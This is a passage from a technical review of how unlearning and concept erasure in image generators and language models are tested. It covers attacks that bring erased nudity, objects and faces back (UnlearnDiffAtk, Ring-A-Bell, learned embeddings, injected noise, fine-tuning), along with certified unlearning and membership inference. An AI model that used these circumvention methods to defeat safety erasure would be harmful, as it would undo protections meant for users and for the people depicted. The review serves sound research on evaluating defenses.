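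### Which randomness to remove from a test

Lucas and colleagues advise testers to remove randomness, while leak@$k$ depends on it, but the two concern different kinds of randomness. The first is the defense's noise, which obscures the model from the tester. Fixing that noise makes gradients, brute-force searches and comparisons between attacks reliable. The second is the random sampling that leak@$k$ uses to measure the model's output probabilities, which are fixed once the weights, the prompt and any added noise are fixed. Greedy decoding would show only the most likely token at each step.

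When a system has both random noise and random decoding, such as ECO with Gaussian noise and a sampling decoder, a tester can fix one draw of the noise, measure how often the answers leak, and repeat this for other draws. If, for example, each answer has a 2% chance of leaking under half of the noise patterns and no chance under the other half, then drawing new noise for every query gives each try a 1% chance of leaking and a 72% chance of at least one leak in 128 tries. If the developer instead draws one pattern and keeps it, half of the possible patterns never leak and the other half have a 92% chance of at least one leak in 128 tries, which averages to 46%. Fixed noise therefore makes a leak over repeated tries less likely on average. It also lets the developer check before release whether the chosen pattern leaks.

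Where the weights are available, a tester need not sample to find rare answers. The probability of a particular answer $y$ with $m$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and a single run of the model over the prompt and the answer gives every factor. If the factors are 0.02, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.8%. Greedy decoding would never show it, and 200 samples would miss it about one time in five, but 128 tries would bring it up with a probability of 65%. The calculation also works when the probability is one in a million, which no practical number of samples would reveal.

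The product covers only one wording, so it is a lower limit on the probability of revealing the information. Sampling with a judge finds wordings the tester did not think of, so there is reason to do both. For a claim about access, the tester should use the temperature and top-p that users will have, including any values they can set themselves. For a claim about knowledge, top-p should be off, because it sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, whatever knowledge remains in the model. Both measurements apply only to the prompts tested, as Scholten and colleagues say of their own bounds. A different prompt may extract much more, as enhanced GCG did with RMU.

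## Erased concepts in image generators that start from noise

Image generators also give varied results for the same prompt, because each picture starts from fresh random noise. Stable Diffusion, the open generator that most researchers in this area attack, is a diffusion model. During training, a program adds noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats these steps, often 50 times. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise.

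Concept erasure is unlearning for such generators, and the target may be an object, an artist's style, a person's face or nudity. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the network to change its predictions for prompts that name the concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, write the new target as

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big].$$

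Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at time step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the weights before and after erasure. ESD subtracts the bracketed term, which is what the prompt adds to the original network's prediction, so naming the concept steers the picture away from that concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) directly calculates new weights for the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leave the weights unchanged and alter each denoising step.

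### How close UnlearnDiffAtk comes to EOT

After ESD has changed the weights, they stay fixed, and the randomness belongs to the generator. A prompt that brings back the erased concept from one starting noise may fail from another. An attacker who applied EOT here would look for a prompt $c'$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_T}\big[s(G_{\theta^*}(z_T, c'))\big],$$

where $z_T$ is the starting noise, $G_{\theta^*}$ the whole generator and $s$ a score for how clearly the concept appears. The gradient would have to pass through every denoising step.

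Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, avoid this with an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk. It takes a picture $x_{\text{tgt}}$ that shows the concept, adds noise to it, and looks for a prompt that helps the erased network predict that noise:

$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_{\text{tgt},t}\mid c')\|^2\big].$$

The idea comes from using diffusion models as classifiers. Of several candidate captions, the one with the lowest prediction error describes the picture best. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a caption depends on its error relative to the errors of the others. Zhang and colleagues bound the expression for this probability and drop the terms that do not contain $c'$, which leaves the formula above. An earlier attack, P4D, needs the original model for comparison in addition to the unlearned one.

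Like EOT, the objective averages over random draws that do not depend on the prompt and whose distribution the attacker knows. But the draws are noise added to a finished picture, not the noise from which the generator starts. A low average error makes pictures like the target more probable under the model, but it does not ensure that the generator will produce one from any particular starting noise. The test used only one starting noise per prompt, set by the seed that came with the prompt in the dataset, so the reported success rate does not show how often the same prompt would work with other seeds.

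In the main test on nudity, Zhang and colleagues put five optimized tokens in front of each of 142 prompts. ESD produced nudity for 20.4% of the prompts without an attack and for 76.1% with UnlearnDiffAtk. Random strings, also limited to 40 steps, raised the rate to 57.8%, about two thirds of the increase from UnlearnDiffAtk. ESD was so easy to get past that a high success rate was weak evidence of a good search.

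Changing only the seed succeeded an average of 14.0% of the time over 40 draws per prompt. If every prompt had the same 14% chance on each draw, 99.8% of prompts would succeed at least once in 40 draws. The prompts surely differ, so the real share is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from an average over single draws, as leak@$k$ showed for text.

### Prompts built without the model, and inputs that are not words

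Ring-A-Bell, from Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, does without the generator altogether. It needs only a text encoder $f$, which turns a prompt into vectors. Hsu and colleagues collect pairs of prompts that differ in the concept alone and average the differences between their encodings to get a concept vector $\hat c$. For a new prompt $P$ they then solve

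$$\min_{\hat P} \; \big\|f(\hat P) - \big(f(P) + \eta\,\hat c\big)\big\|^2,$$

using a genetic algorithm to find real tokens whose encoding is close to the original prompt plus the concept. No noise enters the calculation, so there is nothing to average. The same prompts can go to any generator, including commercial services whose weights are secret, and Hsu and colleagues report that they raised success rates by more than 30% against most erasure methods. The drawback for a tester is that the search never uses the erased model and cannot respond to what the developer changed. If Ring-A-Bell fails, a prompt designed for that model might still succeed.

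Pham and colleagues, by contrast, use full access to the erased model. They freeze its weights, add a made-up word to its vocabulary, and adjust that word's vector until the model accurately predicts the noise in example pictures of the concept. The loss is again an average over noise and time steps, but the attacker may choose any vector, not only those of existing tokens. About 30 pictures were enough for an object. They also varied the noise in the evaluation, generating 500 pictures for each object and each person. Across seven erasure methods, a classifier recognized erased objects in 9.9% of pictures before the attack and 57.9% after it. For two film stars, recognition rose from 8.2% to 67.1%.

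This attack initially failed against negative prompts and SLD, which alter the denoising steps. Pham and colleagues then included those alterations in the attack's loss, and recognition of erased objects rose to 76.2% for negative prompts and 79.5% for the medium setting of SLD, compared with 77.9% for the original model. None of the other five methods exceeded 60.1% under attack, so the two defenses that had resisted the standard attack were the most vulnerable to an adaptive one. The strongest setting of SLD was more resistant, but it could completely change the content of images.

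### Adding noise on the way

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles with several kinds of attack, which they call probes. One probe leaves the prompt unchanged and adds extra random noise after every denoising step. If erasure has only steered the generator away from the concept, the noise may return it to a path that leads to the concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object.

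| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
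| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 52.8% |

ESD-x and ESD-u apply ESD to different layers. RECE repeatedly removes embeddings that would bring the concept back. The task vector method trains a model towards the concept and then subtracts the resulting change in weights. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model against them, much as adversarial training does with classifiers.

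RECE looks nearly as safe as gradient ascent under UnlearnDiffAtk, but a learned embedding brings back the concept in 58.2% of pictures. Against gradient ascent and the task vector, UnlearnDiffAtk does better with a few real tokens than the learned embedding does, even though the embedding can be any vector. This resembles the warning signs for image defenses, but the two tests also differed in their prompts and number of tries. The methods that best resisted the attacks also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

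For the extra-noise figures, Lu and colleagues tried 24 noise settings for each prompt and used a separate model, CLIP, to pick the picture closest to the concept. The 30.7% for ESD-x is therefore comparable to leak@24, not to a single try. If each picture had an independent 1.5% chance of showing the concept and CLIP always found it, the rate over 24 pictures would be about the same.

Even ordinary sampling noise made a difference. With a deterministic sampler, where only the starting noise is random, the erased models almost never produced the concept. With a standard sampler, which adds fresh noise at each step, ESD-x produced it in 20.4% of cases. A tester who uses only the deterministic sampler can therefore miss the concept, just as greedy decoding misses rare answers. Lu and colleagues do not describe picking the best of 24 for the standard sampler, as they did when they added extra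 noise, so it is unclear how much the extra noise contributed beyond the selection.

They also sketch a proof that injected noise makes the erased concept reachable with nonzero probability. But random noise gives almost any picture some tiny probability, even in a model that never learned the concept. The sketch assumes that traces of the concept remain, so only the measured rates can be evidence for those traces.

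Two other probes give the erased model part of the picture to start from. In one, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finishes, which raised STEREO's rate to 21.2%. In the other, the erased model fills a hole in a picture of the object, and all seven methods scored between 61.7% and 69.1%. But the hole covers only a fifth of the picture, and the classifier was also given the rest.

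### Concepts that return after harmless training

An erased concept can come back without any attack. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. They tested seven erasure methods on this and three other tasks. With ESD, a detector recognized the erased celebrities in 14.4% of pictures before the fine-tuning and 95.0% after it. The figure rose from 4.2% to 39.1% with MACE, a method designed to erase many concepts at once, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% with UCE.

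The fine-tuning pictures also showed celebrities, but not the erased ones. They could not teach the model what an erased celebrity looked like, so ESD must have left that information in the weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear model. In this model, some of the concept returns whenever the gradients from new training overlap with the directions that erasure suppressed, and a small overlap can have a large effect where the loss is flat.

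UCE's good result here does not carry over to other attacks. After UCE had erased two film stars, Pham and colleagues used learned embeddings to bring recognition of them back up to 62.3%.

### New defenses and old attacks

*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent figures. Its method keeps the original weights and adds a second network, which takes a single vector summarizing the prompt and generates a small correction to the weights. The correction steers the picture away from the forbidden concept when the prompt asks for it, and is close to zero for other prompts. On 95 nudity prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 0% of cases and Ring-A-Bell in 1.05%, which is one picture. The corresponding rates for ESD, which *UnHype* takes from the STEREO paper, were 43.15% and 35.79%. With no successes in 95 tries, the 95% upper bound on UnlearnDiffAtk's success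 rate against *UnHype* is still about 3%.

Wójcik and colleagues say they followed the earlier evaluation protocol and describe no change to either attack. Ring-A-Bell's method for building prompts cannot take the new network into account. UnlearnDiffAtk could, if its gradient passed through the part that generates the correction, but the paper does not specify whether it did. If it did not, the search optimized the wrong function. Even if it did, the search might have stalled wherever the correction stays fully on, as GCG may have done with RMU.

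An adaptive attack would also select for prompts that keep the correction small. The second network receives only the summary vector, while the generator receives a separate vector for each token, so an attacker could look for prompts whose summary vector is harmless but whose token vectors still carry the concept. Such prompts may not exist, but neither published attack was designed to find them. Wójcik and colleagues report no tests with learned embeddings, altered noise or further fine-tuning. They acknowledge that UnHype responds partly to keywords and can distort a picture of a naked mole rat.

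As with ECO, someone with the weights can switch off the added part and use the original model, so UnHype's results are relevant only to a claim about access.

Other new methods have been tested in similar ways. *ActErase* (2026) uses four published attacks, including UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses two of Lu and colleagues' probes and reports 7.0% recognition with extra noise and 9.4% when the original model starts the picture. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also uses existing attack protocols, though its method is not aimed specifically at robustness. Using the same attacks makes methods easier to compare, but Carlini and colleagues' objection to tests without adaptive attacks applies to all three.

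In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to automate the adaptation. Their language-model agents propose a test, write the code, run it and use the result to design the next test. The agents found 4.3% more failures than the strongest of five other automated testers.

### When a retrained model could draw it anyway

A generator retrained without any pictures of centaurs has still been trained on pictures of horses and men, and a suitable prompt may make it combine them. An attack that gets a centaur out of an erased model refutes the claim that users cannot obtain one. For a claim about the centaur pictures' influence, the retrained model is the baseline, as it was for TOFU, because the same attack might succeed there too.

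Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a rough baseline because its developers filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues took prompts optimized against an erased version 1.4 and tried them on other models. The success rate fell most on version 2.0, but 39.4% of the prompts worked even on a copy of it that had also undergone erasure with a method called Forget-Me-Not. The filter may have missed some pictures, or the model may have assembled nudity from other material, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

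An attack can also supply the concept itself instead of recovering it from the model. Five tokens from Stable Diffusion's vocabulary of about 49,000 can hold at most 78 bits, far too little to describe a picture in detail, but a learned embedding has 768 adjustable numbers fitted to pictures of the concept. Pham and colleagues therefore checked whether learned embeddings could produce concepts a model had never seen. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros, and also tried film characters that were common or nearly absent in Stable Diffusion's training data. In both tests the attack worked much worse for the unfamiliar concept, though they judged this from sample pictures and give no rates. Lu and colleagues did not test a model that had never learned the concept.

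The problem is greatest for attacks that choose the starting noise. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a starting noise from which the erased model recreates a given picture of the erased concept. To find it, they run the denoising steps backwards from the picture with an empty prompt, correcting each step by optimization. They call success "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. But in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it could carry the picture itself. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) notes that noise found this way inherently preserves information about the concept.

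Reference pictures can serve as a control. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) finds starting noise for pictures of the erased concept and for reference pictures, then compares how far each set of noise lies from what the generator would normally draw. If the noise for the erased concept lies much farther away, the model probably contributes less of that concept.

A missing baseline matters more for some concepts than for others. A model cannot learn from other people's faces what a particular actor looks like and which name belongs to the face. ESD's erased celebrities returned after training on other people, which is therefore good evidence that the original training still had an influence, even without a retrained model for comparison. A similar success rate for nudity would be much weaker evidence, because a model can learn a good deal about bodies from paintings, sculpture and beach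 photographs.

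## Noise that comes with a mathematical guarantee

Some noise provably protects a model. Gao and colleagues found that random preprocessing rarely makes an image classifier harder to fool, but they made an exception for randomized smoothing. Certified unlearning also relies on noise. The failure of so many random defenses therefore doesn't justify distrusting all randomness.

### A distance that no attack can cross

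Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. For an image $x$, $g$ returns the class that $f$ picks most often when the image carries random noise $z$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+z) = c], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives the noisy images the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that $g$ then gives the same answer for every changed image $x+\delta$ whose change $\delta$ is shorter than

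$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64. A change of that length could move one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 pixel values by about 5 levels each.

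The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one around $x$ and one around $x+\delta$. They have the same shape and overlap heavily if $\delta$ is short, so $f$ cannot treat them very differently. The worst possible $f$ has a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with exactly 90% of the first cloud on the correct side. The share of the second cloud on that side is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

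which is 61% for a change of length 0.5 and falls to one half at 0.64. Any other classifier that gets 90% of the first cloud right does at least as well on the second.

The proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works or how the attacker found $\delta$. No change within the radius alters the answer of $g$, even if the attacker knows $\sigma$ and can search forever. Averaging gradients over many noise draws doesn't help either, because the guarantee concerns the majority vote and not any single draw. A version with fixed noise, like the one Lucas and colleagues tested, does not have this guarantee. A better proof cannot enlarge the radius without further facts about $f$, because for any longer change, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that has the same two probabilities but is fooled by the change.

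Outside these terms the certificate is silent. It does not establish that the class is correct, and 0.64 is not very far. The limit of 0.031 per pixel used against thermometer encoding allows changes of length up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. For a neural network, the defender also has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, the 95% lower bound on $p_A$ is 99.7%, which gives a radius of 1.37 at $\sigma = 0.5$. With 100,000 copies it is still only 2.0. More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify, as the results on ImageNet show:

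| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct without attack | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only round regions. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes and negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

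### Making two models hard to tell apart

Certified unlearning uses noise to hide a small difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted the definition from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any single record. Let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

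$$\Pr[U(A(D)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f) \in S] + \delta,$$
$$\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(A(D)) \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small probability, not a change to an image. The set $S$ could be all the models that make some test raise an alarm. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test that raises an alarm for 1% of retrained models can raise one for at most 2.7% of unlearned models. Someone given one model, equally likely to be retrained or unlearned, can guess which it is with at most 73% accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is 52.5%. These limits also hold for attacks on activations and for further training, because nothing an attacker computes from the weights can make the two kinds of model easier to tell apart.

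Without noise, unlearned weights can reveal a deleted record even when they are close to the retrained weights. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. If unlearning leaves that weight at 0.001, the record has practically no effect on predictions, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the model was trained on it.

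Suppose the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of either model before release. If the two weight vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the best possible guess about which model was released is right with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$. When $\sigma$ is ten times $d$, that probability is 52%. An attacker who could get 2,500 independently noised copies of the same model could average them and be right 99.4% of the time. But the developer releases only one copy, so every query and gradient reflects the same noise draw, and the attacker can't average the noise away.

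### Removing a record from a linear classifier

Chuan Guo and Laurens van der Maaten had earlier helped design the random input transformations that EOT and BPDA broke. Their removal method, by contrast, comes with a proof. It applies to linear classifiers with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, so that the loss has a single lowest point. The steps are:

1. During training, the developer draws a secret random vector $b$ and adds $b^\top w$ to the loss, where $w$ stands for the weights. Training finds the minimum $w^*$.
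2. To remove a record, the developer estimates where the minimum would be without it, using one Newton step, $w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the record's contribution to the gradient, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data.
3. The estimate is slightly off. At the true minimum the gradient on the remaining data would be zero, but at $w^-$ it is some small vector $u$. The developer computes an upper bound on the length of $u$.
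4. The developer adds up these bounds over successive removals and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds $\sigma\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $b$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, this budget is $0.23\sigma$.

The vector $b$ hides the error because a model with leftover gradient $u$ under $b$ is the exact minimum under $b - u$. An observer who does not know $b$ cannot tell whether the developer removed the record using $b$ or retrained without it using $b - u$. If $u$ is short compared with the spread of $b$, the two explanations are about equally likely.

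In a test on photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, which let them remove more than 10,000 records before having to retrain. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for training. Unusual records used up more of the budget. Among handwritten digits, for example, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had the largest effect on the weights. The certificate covers only the classifier, which was the last layer of the system. It does not cover the large network that supplied the classifier's inputs, because that network was trained on other pictures, which counted as public.

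### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has no single lowest point, so the bound on the Newton step does not apply. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use noisy fine-tuning instead. The developer shortens the weight vector to length $C_0$ if it is longer, then repeats

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\big(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

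Here $g_t$ is the gradient on the retain set, and clipping limits its norm to $C_1$. The learning rate is $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero.

The proof compares this procedure with the same procedure applied to a retrained model. The two weight vectors start at most $2C_0$ apart. Both runs use only the retain set, so the clipped gradients can push them apart by at most $2\gamma C_1$ per step. The pull towards zero shrinks the gap, and the noise masks part of what is left. After enough steps, the distributions of the two weight vectors differ by no more than the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ allow. The developer can then stop adding noise and fine-tune normally on the retain set, which does not weaken the guarantee because it uses nothing from the forget set. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the loss.

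The comparison model is a retrained model given the same noisy treatment. A procedure that replaced all the weights with noise would pass perfectly, so the certificate does not guarantee that the model is useful.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights, using it to unlearn a random 10% of the training images with $\varepsilon = 1$. The method took 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. Accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy steps and recovered quickly afterwards. The researchers take the quick recovery as a sign that the model had kept useful information.

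Their reported settings make that doubtful. In one run, the pull towards zero halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of the original weights remains. Each gradient step is at most 0.1 long, while the noise added at each step is about 35 long. The head start over retraining may therefore come more from the scale of the random weights than from anything the original model had learned.

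Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general argument that supports the same conclusion. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, including an untrained network's. If noisy fine-tuning of the trained model reliably gave good accuracy after a few steps, it would have to do nearly as well starting from an untrained network, which would make it a faster way to train. So this kind of certificate cannot guarantee both good accuracy and a real speedup over retraining. In their test on a small vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps.

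They propose two changes. One is to divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, which keeps the variance the same but makes each disturbance smaller. The other is to replace the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models, which allows much less noise. When unlearning one CIFAR-10 class, the modified method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, compared with 86.1% in 46 minutes for retraining.

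The certificate now depends on the estimated distance, as Dolgova and Stich acknowledge. They estimate it from only ten pairs of training runs, with some of the data left out of one run in each pair. Even if the distance stayed below the chosen limit in all ten pairs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of exceeding that limit in a new run would be 26%, while the certificate uses a $\delta$ of 0.00001. The distance also has to be estimated again when the kind of deletion changes.

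Neither paper applies its method to a large language model. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, so at the same $\sigma$, the noise added to a model with seven billion weights would be about 590 times as long as the noise added to the network with 20,000. Koloskova and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Membership inference

Without a certificate, researchers have to measure how well an attacker can tell the models apart. They usually use membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. After unlearning, the attacker tries to tell from the model's response to an example whether that example was unlearned or was never in the training data.

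A simple attack applies one rule to all examples, such as a single confidence threshold. Suppose that models retrained without an easy picture have 97% confidence on it and models that unlearned it have 99%, while for a hard picture the figures are 30% and 60%. No single threshold separates both pairs, but a separate threshold for each picture does. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, built an attack called U-LiRA that adapts its rule to each example. For each example, U-LiRA collects the confidence of many models that unlearned the example and many that never saw it, fits a normal distribution to each group, and checks which distribution better fits the confidence of the model under attack.

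They trained 256 image classifiers and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the simple attack were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the simple attack was right less than 55% of the time, which looks close to guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the simple attack had been right exactly 55% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right 60% to 65% of the time.

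That is still below the 73% that a certificate with $\varepsilon = 1$ allows. But 73% is a ceiling for every possible attack, while the other figure is the average result of one attack. The average also hides differences between examples. For every method, some forgotten examples became easier to identify after unlearning than before. So did some examples that nobody had asked to remove. One method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, made nearly 70% of those other examples easier to identify.

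The results were worse for a language model that Hayes and colleagues had fine-tuned on invented personal details, false answers and random strings. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for everything except the random strings. Those were hardest to identify after two rounds of unlearning, then became easy again because their losses had grown abnormally large. The researchers also tried to evade the attack by no longer unlearning a string once its loss matched that of models that had never seen it. The losses of those strings often kept rising anyway, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

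*Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that most unlearning papers use a simple attack on the loss and report average accuracy or recall. Its preliminary experiments confirmed that a method can withstand this attack but fail against a stronger one.

Membership inference has its own version of obfuscated gradients. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) uses the term "confidence masking" for defenses that distort a model's confidence scores, for example by adding noise, but leave its predicted labels alone. Attacks that rely on the scores then fail, although the model still treats its training examples differently. The paper's attack uses only the labels. It measures how much an input must change before its label flips, which tends to be more for training examples. This worked about as well as attacks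 that use undistorted scores, so the defenses had not removed the leak.

U-LiRA can fail in a similar way. Hayes and colleagues point out that an unlearning method might split the confidence values for an example into two clusters. A single normal distribution would fit them badly, so the attack would do poorly, even if a person could tell the two groups apart at a glance.

### Noise without a proof

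The first unlearning competition, at NeurIPS 2023, shows how common it is to add noise without a proven guarantee. The 1,121 teams tried to make an age-estimation model forget some of the people whose photographs it was trained on. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) analysed seven of the leading entries. Six of them reset some of the weights or added Gaussian noise to them, then trained on the retain set to restore the model's performance. This looks much like noisy fine-tuning, but without the clipping and the calculated noise level that the proof requires.

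The organizers therefore estimated $\varepsilon$ by attack. They ran each entry 512 times, retrained 512 models, and compared the two groups' confidence on each forgotten photograph. A rule that tries to separate the groups has a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), and the estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$

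If the best rule has error rates of 20% in both directions, $\hat\varepsilon$ is about 1.4. The organizers tried many rules with one or two thresholds and kept the highest $\hat\varepsilon$ for each photograph. Sampling error aside, this value is a lower limit on the true $\varepsilon$, since a better attack could only raise the estimate, whereas a certificate gives an upper limit.

Several entries scored better than established methods, and the ranking was stable in most variations of the test. Triantafillou and colleagues count this as progress but caution that the teams had tuned their entries to this score. The entry with the best forgetting score had pruned 99% of the weights and lost the most when the score included accuracy.

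The version of the test that needs the least compute, which the competition used, seems to have favoured noise whether or not it helped remove the influence of the photographs. All 512 unlearned models came from one original model. A method that adds no noise produces 512 similar models, which are easy to tell from 512 separately retrained ones even if the method has removed that influence well. Adding noise makes the models more varied. Triantafillou and colleagues found that this version underrated the one entry without explicit noise, relative to versions of the test that started from many originals, and they suggest much the same explanation.

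### Who can draw the noise again

Whether noise protects anything depends on whether the attacker can redraw it and whether a proof covers what the attacker then sees. An attacker can average away noise that is redrawn for every query, so a guarantee has to hold for the average, as it does in randomized smoothing. If the developer draws the noise once and releases the result, the attacker can't average it away, but that single draw may still reveal everything. RMU draws its random vector once, with no proof limiting what the finished weights reveal, and attackers recovered from them nearly all the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

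Certified unlearning has a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that the attacker sees only one noised model. If a developer released ten independently noised versions of the same model, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantees would add up to $\varepsilon = 10$, and the limit on the attacker's correct guesses would rise from 73% to 99.995%.

An attacker who kept a copy of the original model has an even greater advantage. In Guo and colleagues' method, both models use the same $b$, so subtracting the old weights from the new ones cancels the noise and leaves exactly $H^{-1}\Delta$, the effect of the removed record. The certificate remains valid because it never covered an attacker who has both models. Retraining does not solve this either. Grimes and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that compared the models before and after deletion were often more successful against full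 retraining than against unlearning. This is the realistic threat for a model whose weights anyone could download before the deletion request.

### Facts in the remaining records

Even a perfect certificate supports only the claim about influence. Suppose the biography and the encyclopedia article both give a person's birthplace, and the developer removes the biography with $\varepsilon = 1$. If the comparison model, which learned the birthplace from the encyclopedia, fails to give it correctly in 5% of training runs, then by the definition the unlearned model can fail in at most about 13.6%. It must therefore give the birthplace at least 86% of the time, so a method that meets this guarantee cannot reliably remove the fact.

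For knowledge of weapons, a smaller $\varepsilon$ only guarantees that the model is closer to a comparison model that has the knowledge. Koloskova and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the removal of data points and treat the removal of topics as a separate problem. Putting documents with the dangerous information into the forget set would help only if the developer found them all, because the proof takes the forget set as given and provides no way to check whether a document is missing.

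## Hidden or removed: what a successful recovery attack proves

Certified unlearning has not reached large language models, so most of what researchers know about unlearning in them comes from attacks. If an attack gets the knowledge out, the obvious conclusion is that it was still in the weights. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The attack recovered knowledge and did not merely raise a test score.
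2. The attack did not supply the knowledge.
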